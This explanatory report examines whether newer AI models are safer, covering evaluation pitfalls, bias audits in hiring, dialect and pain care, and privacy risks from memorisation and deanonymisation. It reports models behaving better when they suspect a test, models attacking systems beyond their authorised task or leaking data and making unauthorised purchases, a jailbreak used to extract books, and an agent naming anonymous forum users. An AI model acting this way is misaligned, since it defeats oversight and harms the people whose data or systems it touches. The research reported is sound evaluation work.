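A test can reward the wrong thing even when its grader makes no mistakes. HealthBench tends to favour long answers, which have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On the main version of the test, GPT-5.5 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra before the adjustment (58.4 to 56.9), and Astra scores higher after it (58.3 to 56.5). The ranking therefore depends on how useful the extra text was to the person asking.

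Two runs of the same test can also give different scores by chance, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose the fall from 4 harmful answers to 1 came from testing each model once on 1,000 questions. If two equally safe models gave five harmful answers between them, the newer one would give at most one of them about 19% of the time, which is the same as the chance of getting four or more heads in five coin tosses. The fall would therefore be weak evidence of progress.

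Readers can't make this calculation without the number of questions. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra did not give this number for the company's internal hallucination test. The magazine also described AI companies re-running tests under different conditions to get the highest score. If a company publishes only its best run, luck will tend to make the new model look better.

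### Model changes and product changes

An improvement that people notice in a product may come from something other than the model. OpenAI tested its models on simulated office work and counted unintended outcomes, such as leaked data and unauthorised purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol had such an outcome in 18.8% of cases, but in only 8.0% when OpenAI gave it instructions about when to ask for the user's approval. For Astra, the rates were 3.4% without the instructions and 3.0% with them. Moving from Sol to Astra therefore cuts the rate by 82% without the instructions but by 63% with them, and ordinary users get the instructions by default.

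A product's safeguards can also hide a decline in the underlying model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions with the same trained parameters but different safeguards. With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, unlike GPT-6 Astra, also tested without them. All the versions with full safeguards refused, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

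### When a model recognises the test

Some models can detect that a conversation is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic found signs of it in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, the model's responses included suspicions that it was being tested, especially when the scenario was strange (Fortune, 2025). A model that identifies a conversation as a possible test may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes it look safer than it is.

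Testers can still compare models that behave better when they recognise a test, as long as all the models do this equally often. The comparison becomes misleading when newer models recognise more tests. Suppose two models each misbehave in 4% of real situations but never when they recognise a test. The older one recognises a quarter of tests and the newer one half. Testers will measure rates of 3% and 2%, and will report that misbehaviour fell by a third, although the rate in real situations hasn't changed.

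This may be happening with OpenAI's recent models. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Mowshowitz noted, citing OpenAI's November 2026 system card, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more awareness. Its behaviour in real use could therefore be somewhat worse even though its alignment scores held steady.

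The trend is uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol was released between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but Apollo found that it voiced awareness of being tested in only 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. Apollo warned that Sol might have been less aware of the tests, or might only have shown its awareness less. The two figures for GPT-5.5, 43% and 27.7%, also suggest that the result depends heavily on how testers set up the measurement.

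Researchers can partly check for the problem. OpenAI looks for "metagaming", its term for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario. The company says tests in which this appears can be treated much like ones whose questions leaked into training. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check can't remove cases in which a model recognised the test without writing it down.

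Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges, where it sometimes attacked software projects outside its task. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the setting was fake. The institute noted that if Astra attacks only when it correctly reasons that the targets are simulated, the results are weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones.

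### A checklist for claims that newer models are safer

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it described a new test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible hacking task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The questions below apply to any claim of this kind and are answered here for this one.

- Does the claim concern the rate, the worst cases or the total? It concerns a rate, on tasks that OpenAI chose because they were among the hardest.
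- Which versions and settings did the testers compare, and did they include the product's safeguards? OpenAI left out the safeguards. At the highest reasoning effort, its system card gives Sol's rate as 55.4%.
- Where did the questions come from, and did the developer train on similar ones? OpenAI designed the test after an incident in which earlier models had overstepped their tasks. It says it did not build training exercises to match the test, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks.
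- What did the grader count as a failure? It counted a substantial attack on either of two decoy services, so the test gives little evidence about other kinds of overstepping.
- How many attempts does the percentage represent? For a result of zero, dividing 3 by the number of attempts shows how high the true rate could plausibly be.
- Could the model have recognised the test? OpenAI found far more metagaming here than in the replayed coding tasks. Astra's was largely about whether the task was impossible on purpose.
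- Did anybody outside the company test similar behaviour? The AI Security Institute did, in its own simulation. Astra broke the intended limits in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

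## Do newer models still insult or disadvantage groups of people?

Current chatbots hardly ever respond to ordinary prompts with slurs. It is harder to tell whether they treat people equally, because test results depend on the task, the model and how the test reveals a person's race or sex.

### Slurs and open stereotypes

Before 2025, researchers often measured toxic language by giving a model the start of a sentence and checking how the model completed it. *When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) describes several of these tests. RealToxicityPrompts has 100,000 sentence openings from the web, with scores from a program that estimates how offensive a text is. BOLD has 23,679 openings from Wikipedia pages that mention particular professions, genders, races, religions and political ideologies. Researchers can use it to check, for example, whether a model writes crueller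 sentences about Muslims than about Christians.

The BBQ test uses multiple-choice questions to check models for stereotypes. A question might mention a young man and an old man and ask which is bad with computers. The right answer is that nobody can tell, unless the question adds a fact that settles it.

Newer models do very well on these tests. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on BOLD and BBQ. No model had a toxicity score above 0.0006, which is practically zero, on 1,000 BOLD prompts, and all answered between 91% and 95% of 1,800 BBQ questions correctly. Much of the improvement is a few years old. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarizes earlier work in which GPT-4 already showed little or no bias on tests of this kind.

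The scores probably make the models look somewhat better than they are, because BOLD and BBQ have been public for years and newer models may have trained on them. The prompts are also in English and don't try to provoke the model, so the scores don't measure deliberate misuse or the weaker service that speakers of some other languages get.

A model can also avoid stereotypes in a way that makes it less informative. Bhargava and colleagues wrote 697 scenarios in which two people have identical qualifications but differ in stated traits such as race, gender or class. They asked each model who was likely to get the better outcome and, separately, who should get it. When the two people differed in race, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted unequal outcomes in 82% of scenarios, usually in line with documented discrimination. GPT-5.5 predicted unequal outcomes in 2%. Someone asking what discrimination to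 expect from a landlord would probably learn less from GPT-5.5.

### Who gets the interview

In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Most of America's largest companies use Workday's screening software. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), an audit published the same month, tested 14 language models as hiring managers.

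The researchers used a method that economists developed to study human employers. For each of about 6,000 real job advertisements, they invented four pairs of applicants. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. The model saw one application at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

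The race gap, in percentage points, is

gap = (share of White-coded applications accepted − share of Black-coded applications accepted) × 100

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-coded applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-coded applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs makes its acceptance rate 2.12 percentage points higher for White-coded applicants. Pairs in which it accepted or rejected both applicants don't affect this gap. If names made no consistent difference, the 1,396 split decisions should have divided about evenly, and chance would almost never produce a split this uneven.

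GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of all applicants, so a gap of 2.12 points is large relative to its rejection rate. It rejected roughly 8% of White-coded applications and 10% of Black-coded ones, so a Black-coded name raised the chance of rejection by about a quarter.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-coded names. Nine favoured Black-coded names (seven after correcting for the number of models tested), and the gaps in the other four were small enough to be due to chance. In the gender comparison, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women.

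| Model | Race gap (positive favours White-coded names) | Gender gap (positive favours men) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (may be chance) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 (may be chance) | −0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (may be chance) | +0.11 (may be chance) |
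| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models from copying the prejudice in their training text to overcorrecting for it, and later brought them closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, but the other models fit it less well. GLM-5.1, from April 2026, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black-coded names, and two Llama models released four months apart differed by almost three points. The audit also did not test post-training itself, for example by comparing the same model before and after it.

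Despite this result, names may have influenced GPT-5.4-mini's decisions. It made 1,775 split decisions, more than GPT-3.5-turbo, but they favoured the two groups almost equally (871 to 904). Some of these splits may be random, since models can give different answers to an identical prompt even at settings meant to prevent this. But if names caused the rest, individual applicants still gained or lost interviews, even though neither group lost out overall.

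The audit has other limits. It tested only one model from 2023, so its comparison over time relies on a single older model. All the models got the same prompt, and a real employer's instructions might produce a different gap. OpenAI's GPT-5 family models were tested with written reasoning switched off, although many people now use such models with it on. GPT-5.4-mini is a small, cheap model, so it may not behave like the largest ones.

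In a separate experiment, Bhargava and colleagues wrote hiring scenarios in which a model had to pick one of two equally qualified people. Averaged over both orders of presentation, all six models leaned towards the candidate from the marginalised group, which supports the direction of the reversal. But for at least some models, the order had a larger effect than the candidates' traits. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a preference of 0.80 for the candidate presented first and 0.11 for the marginalised candidate. An employer who used such a model to compare applicants in alphabetical order could end up favouring people whose names come early in the alphabet.

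Some employers delete names before screening, but other details can reveal an applicant's background. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models tested on inferring ethnicity from these details did so almost perfectly, mostly from languages. Across 18 models, hiring decisions favoured CVs with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Some male markers, such as a robotics club, might pass for relevant experience in a technical job, which the researchers considered in their robustness checks. The markers were deliberately stereotypical, so real CVs might produce smaller differences.

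The reversal Gao and colleagues found may therefore not extend to subtler signs of ethnicity. The two studies covered different countries and groups, so they don't directly contradict each other.

### Stereotypes in invented people

Hiring tests measure allocational harm, meaning lost opportunities. The trend looks worse for representational harm, such as stereotyped descriptions of a group. Cao and colleagues asked 12 models to invent "diverse" user profiles, each with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. They collected 10,000 profiles from each model and checked whether identity predicted the other details.

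Their score starts from a standard statistic called Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n × m))

Here n is the number of profiles, χ² measures how far the observed combinations are from what we would expect if the two traits were unrelated, and m is one less than the smaller of the two traits' category counts. Suppose a model invents 50 men and 50 women, and half of the 100 people are engineers and half are nurses. If gender and job were unrelated, we would expect 25 people in each combination. If 30 men and 20 women are engineers, χ² is 4, m is 1, and V is √(4/100) = 0.2. If every man is an engineer and every woman is a nurse, V is 1.

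Cao and colleagues then rescaled V so that they could compare traits with different numbers of categories. A score above 1 means a very strong link. The average score across 16 combinations of traits, such as ethnicity with occupation, fell from 0.803 for GPT-3.5 to 0.707 for GPT-4 and 0.678 for GPT-4o, but rose to 0.838 for GPT-4.1 and 0.950 for GPT-5. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes did not significantly reduce any of the 16 scores.

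The average does not show that GPT-5 improved in some respects. The link between gender and social class was weaker in GPT-5 than in GPT-3.5 (0.398 compared with 0.493), but the link between ethnicity and occupation was stronger (1.368 compared with 1.132).

The score counts any link between identity and other traits, so a higher score also doesn't necessarily mean more harmful stereotypes. GPT-5 gave 22% of its lesbian characters jobs in computing, compared with an average of about 4% in the earlier GPT models. This goes against a stereotype, but it can still raise the score if other groups get fewer such jobs. It is safer to conclude that GPT-5 linked identity more closely to other traits than to conclude that it was more prejudiced. Such links can still be a problem for a company that uses invented customers to design products, or a teacher who uses a chatbot to write stories for a class.

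### Bias against a dialect

Bias is overt when a model treats people unequally in a test that names their group openly, and covert when indirect signs of the group, such as a dialect, trigger the unequal treatment. Names are also indirect signs, but hiring studies have used them for decades, so developers may find bias based on names easier to notice and correct than bias based on dialect.

In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested language models for covert bias, adapting a method in which people listen to recordings in different dialects and judge the speakers. They gave the models tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and in standard American English, and measured which adjectives the models linked to the writer. The models more often linked writers of African American English with words like "lazy" and "dirty" (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues,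 2026, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*). When the prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, the models were more positive. According to Haq and Saldías, this contrast was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained with human feedback. Making models larger did not solve the problem either.

These results suggest that post-training taught the models to speak politely about African Americans without removing negative associations with the way some African Americans write. A developer who tested only for overt bias would have seen progress and missed these associations.

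Kondapally and colleagues took 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in each dialect, and asked three models to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 for 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness. They compared the ratings using Cohen's d, which is the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

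When the models rated tweets separately, they scored the standard English versions as more articulate, with effects between about 0.59 and 0.69. Differences in ratings of determination were negligible. The bias generally grew when both tweets appeared together, and DeepSeek-V3's average effect rose by about 52%. This matters for hiring and school admissions, where a model may rank people against each other.

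Labelling the dialect increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini in side-by-side comparisons. This may not contradict the 2024 finding that models gave kinder responses when race was explicit, because the tests were different. Kondapally and colleagues showed the model the tweet along with the name of its dialect, and asked about the tweet rather than its author. A model might avoid insulting African Americans as a group but still rate the writing lower when its dialect is labelled.

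The study appeared in 2026 but tested three older models, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. It shows that dialect bias persisted in models released after GPT-4, but it is weak evidence about GPT-6 or current versions of Claude. In the same study, training Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same scores reduced the gap for some traits and increased it for others.

Users who write in a dialect sometimes get fewer refusals. Haq and Saldías gave two small models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, prompts on gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when a user claimed to be Black. When the instruction was in African American English instead, refusals almost disappeared, but the answers were more negative about the people and groups they described. The models may have been reacting partly to informality, because the researchers wrote the dialect instructions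 with help from a language model and included slang such as "Yo".

### Word associations and written reasoning

Another way to look for covert bias is to ask a model to match words. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues designed a test in which a model gets a shuffled list, half of it about careers and half about family, and must put a name such as Ben or Julia next to each word. The score is

score = share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

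Suppose the model gives Ben five of seven career words and gives Julia three of seven family words. The score is 5/7 + 3/7 − 1, or about 0.14. A perfectly stereotyped answer scores 1 and a perfectly reversed one scores −1. Because of the subtraction, a model that writes "Ben" next to every word scores 0, since it hasn't linked him with careers more than with family.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026), models took this test with and without writing out their reasoning first. The test covered 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with 50 runs for each.

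| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

GPT's and Claude's scores fell by about 70%, while Gemini's and Llama's did not change significantly. The Claude comparison is more convincing because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. For GPT, they compared GPT-4.1 with o3, which differ in more than reasoning.

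The improvement also depended on the stereotype. Links between race and guilt weakened most, while links between skin tone and good or bad qualities barely changed. Apsel and Jones suggest this is because words such as "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people. Reasoning also did not reduce bias towards neutral words that usually appear alongside positive or negative words, such as "restore" and "cause". A plausible explanation is that some models correct their answers when they detect a sensitive stereotype in the question. If so, reasoning would help less in everyday tasks where the stereotype is harder to spot, and a model might look fairer in an obvious test than in real use.

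Reasoning also does not reliably help with decisions about people. Tan and colleagues found that asking models to explain each hiring decision before giving it did not consistently make the results fairer, and made some worse.

Memory can add bias that was not in the original model. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) simulated 100 exchanges with six models that stored past conversations. Some of the user's questions came with prejudiced remarks, such as blaming a setback at work on a colleague's ethnic group. Every 20 exchanges, the researchers asked the model to make decisions about people who differed only in traits such as age or religion. Bias grew over time and spread to groups that the remarks had not mentioned. Labelling each exchange for fairness before storing it reduced this growth by more than half. Real users may make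 such remarks less often, but testing a model without its memory would miss any bias that memory adds.

### Patients in pain

Doctors in the United States give Black and Hispanic patients less treatment for pain than White patients, and a model trained on medical writing could recommend the same. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a study of GPT-2 and GPT-3 found that treatment decisions varied with race and gender. A later study of GPT-4 and Gemini, using 40 real cases, found no effect of race or gender on pain ratings or opioid recommendations.

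Young and Matthews ran a much larger audit with 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, some of them in several settings. They wrote six cases of acute pain and added 50 that clinicians had written for the GPT-3 study. Each patient appeared in eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, which were either stated or implied by a name. They compared each version with the one describing a White man in the same case.

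In the main analysis, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a reliable difference. Without a correction for the number of comparisons, about 69 would have crossed the usual 5% threshold by chance. Tests also showed that any differences between groups in pain ratings were smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. In analyses of individual models, the few differences that remained significant after correction favoured Black patients.

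The evidence on opioids is less reassuring because the smaller first part of the audit could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often patients received a strong opioid. A gap that large would be serious, so failing to find one doesn't show that these decisions are fair.

The answers varied far more between models than between patients. The same White man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings. Some of this variation may come from differences in software and prompt format. Even so, a hospital that worried only about racial bias could overlook how its choice of model affects every patient.

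Other medical tests have found more bias. Young and Matthews describe an audit of 12 models in which accuracy on medical questions differed by 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups. In their own earlier study of emergency triage, changing a patient's gender changed the decision in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model. But in research on six models acting as clinical agents, 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated trials with an identical prompt led to a different decision. Some of the apparent gender bias in triage could therefore be random variation, although 43.8% is well above that range.

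The pain results are encouraging for one kind of decision, but they don't show that medical advice is now free of bias. Young and Matthews used one prompt that required answers in a fixed format, and none of the models they name in their summary is a flagship from 2026.

### Different signs of the same group

Most of these studies indicate a person's race in one or two ways, such as a name or an explicit statement. If the result depends on which cue a researcher picks, a reported gap may reflect the cue more than how the model treats the group.

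In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this objection with 14.8 million prompts. They asked GPT-5.2 and two smaller models whether to see a doctor, what salary to request and whether an employer or someone else had broken the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. The prompts revealed race and gender through a name, an earlier conversation or an explicit description, and race also through dialect.

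In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three topics, at least two signs of race gave reliably opposite results, with one suggesting that the model favoured Black users and another that it favoured White users. Signs of gender also gave reliably opposite results in eight of the nine combinations. A researcher who used only one sign would have got a result whose direction disagreed with the majority of signs in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

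The result that most signs support isn't necessarily right, because three artificial signs can outnumber the one that people actually use. With millions of prompts, even very small differences can also be statistically reliable, and names and earlier conversations generally produced gaps close to zero. The finding most weakens studies that report a small gap from a single sign, including the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. Their result about names may be sound, but it doesn't show how the same models would treat an applicant who wrote a cover letter in African American English.

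Signs of a user's race differ in their effects partly because models don't always recognise them. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified 99.3% of users whom the prompt described as Black, but only 9.7% of those who wrote in African American English. A dialect can affect the answer even if the model never connects it with race. OLMo-2, one of the smaller models, never guessed that a dialect speaker was Black, but it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. It may have been reacting to grammar or informality. A Black user gets worse advice either way, but the cause matters to developers because training a model to ignore race would not stop it from reacting to informal grammar.

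Young and Matthews describe a study of hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names showed a reliable difference. Asking for ratings rather than rankings affected the results about as much as changing the names did.

Bias therefore varies by task and does not simply rise or fall with each new model. GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-coded names in the hiring audit, but in the dialect study it rated African American English as less articulate than standard English with the same meaning. Averaging the two results would understate how unfairly the model treats people affected by either bias. To judge whether GPT-4o-mini does more harm overall than GPT-3.5-turbo, researchers would need to test both models on the same tasks. They would also need to know how often people use the models for each task, how users reveal who they are, and how much a worse answer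 harms them.

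## Do newer models still reveal or infer private information?

A man who takes warfarin has kept his heart condition from his employer, but a language model could expose it in several ways. If the developer trained the model on a web page that mentions his diagnosis, the model might repeat the diagnosis. If he complains on a forum under a false name about blood tests and foods he has to avoid, a model might infer his condition and his identity. If he confides in a chatbot, the company stores the conversation, and the chatbot might mention his heart condition months later in an email it drafts to his manager.

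The biggest privacy improvement in newer models is that they reproduce less of their training text. But inferring private information is now cheap enough to do for large numbers of people, and chatbots keep more of what users tell them.

### Reproducing training text

A model has memorised a passage if it has stored it well enough to reproduce it nearly word for word. The passage is extractable if someone can prompt the model to produce it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training text and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50 (about 38 words).

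A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 and picks tokens at random according to its probabilities, it will reproduce a 50-token passage exactly only about once in 200 attempts. An exact match of that length is therefore hard to explain unless the model has stored the passage.

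Short matches are weaker evidence of memorization, because a good model can guess the endings of many sentences. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether OLMo 2, a model whose training text is public, could supply the last ten tokens of Wikipedia passages. It completed 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of similar passages outside its training data, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were probably guesses. Cooper and colleagues would call a passage extractable only if the model is more likely to write it than comparable unseen text, and is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

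Repetition increases memorisation because training adjusts the model to make a passage more likely each time it appears. A larger model has more parameters in which to store details. A longer prompt makes memorised text easier to extract because it rules out other continuations. Thousands of letters begin with "Dear Sir", but very few share the same first page.

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data, some with names and contact details, according to *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026). Carlini's 2023 follow-up found that extraction rose consistently with model size and repetition, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The effect of prompt length is less consistent. In *The Model's Language Matters* (2025), Mishra, Boutet and Magnana trained small models on medical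 text in four languages and found that longer prompts generally extracted more, but in English the number of extracted passages levelled off and then fell.

Google's measurements show that its newer models memorise less than its older ones, so size is not the only factor. Its *Gemma* (2024) report found that the first Gemma model memorised about as much as the older PaLM, including some text that might be personal. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports a memorisation rate below 0.1% for the next version, with lower-severity personal information in only 0.00026% of the memorised text. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) both report much lower memorisation than in earlier models, and no personal information in the memorised text.

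The Gemini test used more than 700,000 training documents, and its scanner for personal information tends to flag too much, so its result of zero is fairly convincing. But Google tested its own models, and the latest of these reports is from 2025.

People who aren't trying to extract anything will usually see even less training text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) found that ordinary sentences used as prompts reproduced far less of it than deliberate extraction tests did. An empty prompt or a single common word often reproduced as much as the deliberate tests, but most of that text was software licences, code and templates.

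### Whole books from commercial chatbots

Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They chose mostly books that another model was known to have memorised. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 went along with direct requests, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers used a jailbreak. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

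| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest recovered passage | Jailbreak needed to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes |

The share recovered is a measure called near-verbatim recall:

recall = words in long matching passages ÷ words in the whole book

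A passage counts only if at least 100 of its words match the book, in order and with very small gaps, so a paraphrase of an entire chapter would score zero. A low score can still represent a lot of text, since 4.0% of this book is about 3,200 words.

The score is a lower limit on what a model has memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and the researchers recovered more when they started again from each chapter of the books. They also used different settings for each model and mostly reported the best run, so they decline to rank the models. Most attempts with other books recovered 10% or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of four books, two of them still in copyright. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and the extraction failed.

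Google's tests and the book study can both be right about Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though they seem to conflict. A bestselling novel probably appears in the training text many times, in copies and quotations, while most web pages appear once or a few times. A model can therefore memorise almost nothing from an average document but nearly all of a few famous ones.

For privacy, this suggests that a diagnosis mentioned on one obscure page is fairly safe, while facts about well-known people are less safe. Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, asked Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures, including actors, politicians and federal judges. It always gave a precise birthday, and it gave a consistent email address in 58% of cases and a consistent home address in 54%. Consistent answers aren't necessarily correct, since a model can repeat the same invented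 address. Many celebrities' birthdays are already on Wikipedia, but revealing a judge's real home address would be much more serious, because it could help somebody attack the judge.

Private individuals face more risk when an organisation fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on its own records, such as patient files or support tickets. Fine-tuning uses less text than the original training and repeats it more often, so each record has more influence. *TRAP* (2026) notes that fine-tuned models leak personal information at higher rates. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning raised memorisation from 0–5% to 60–75%. Google found no personal data in Gemini's output, but a hospital can't assume from this that its own chatbot is safe.

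### Working out who somebody is

A model can also reveal information that nobody wrote down. Earlier research showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested whether models could also name the writer.

Researchers can't easily check a guess about someone who is truly anonymous. Lermen and colleagues therefore found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a description of each person based on their posts. The agent correctly identified 226 people, misidentified 25, and gave no name for the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

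Two numbers describe this result:

recall = correct names ÷ people the agent could have named = 226 ÷ 338 = 67%

precision = correct names ÷ all names given = 226 ÷ 251 = 90%

An attacker can raise precision by naming people only when very confident, but will then identify fewer of them. In a larger experiment, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Software compared profile summaries to find likely matches, and language models then chose among these and checked the choice.

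| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Comparing summaries only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With a final check by GPT-5.2, low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With a final check by GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

In the easier task, more reasoning helped only when the attacker needed to be almost certain. In a harder task, matching people's comments about films in different Reddit communities, high effort raised recall from 5.2% to 8.5% at 90% precision and from 1.4% to 2.8% at 99%. Recall also depended heavily on how many films people mentioned. At 90% precision, it was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

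These experiments compare settings of one model rather than model generations. The closest comparison over time uses interviews with scientists whose names Anthropic had removed. Li identified 6 of 24 scientists, and the agent used by Lermen and colleagues later identified 9 of 33, which is nearly the same proportion. The two attempts covered different selections of interviews, and people judged the matches by hand. The evidence that newer models are better at identifying people is therefore indirect. More reasoning improves the results, and newer models generally reason better.

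The accuracy figures probably overstate the danger to careful people. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide, and may reveal more in other ways. Everybody in the main experiments also had a match to find, which is unlikely in real life. Suppose an attacker examines 10,000 accounts, of which only 100 belong to people on a list. If the method correctly names half of those 100 and wrongly names 2% of the other 9,900, it produces 50 correct names and 198 wrong ones, so an employer who trusted the results would mostly accuse the wrong people.

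A more cautious attacker would do better. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find about 9% of the people with matches at 90% precision. They think a skilled investigator would notice the same clues. But models make the search cheaper, and few people would have paid an investigator to spend hours on an ordinary forum user.

### What companies and chatbots keep

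Companies' data collection can spread a user's chatbot conversations even when a model doesn't memorise or infer anything. When Mireshghallah and Li reviewed company policies in autumn 2025, OpenAI trained on chats from free and Plus users unless they opted out. Google collected Gemini chats by default and kept them for 18 months, or up to three years if a human reviewer had read them. xAI used data from its social network, X, by default, and users could not withdraw data that had already gone into a model. Some of these policies may have changed since.

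Anthropic had been stricter, but in September 2025 it began training on consumer chats unless users opted out. For users who did not opt out, it also extended storage from 30 days to five years. All these companies generally gave business customers better protection.

The settings had exceptions. If a user rated an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI could train on the whole conversation even if the user had opted out. In May 2025, a court order in a lawsuit by the *New York Times* also required OpenAI to keep chats that consumers had deleted. Security failures have also exposed chats. In January 2025, researchers found an open database belonging to the Chinese company DeepSeek, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat histories. Grok users who pressed a "share" button unknowingly made more than 370,000 conversations searchable online.

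Memory features add another risk because the chatbot can pass on what it has stored. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people with unusual personal details and had them chat with each product. If a product later repeated one of these details, the detail must have come from the conversations and not from general knowledge.

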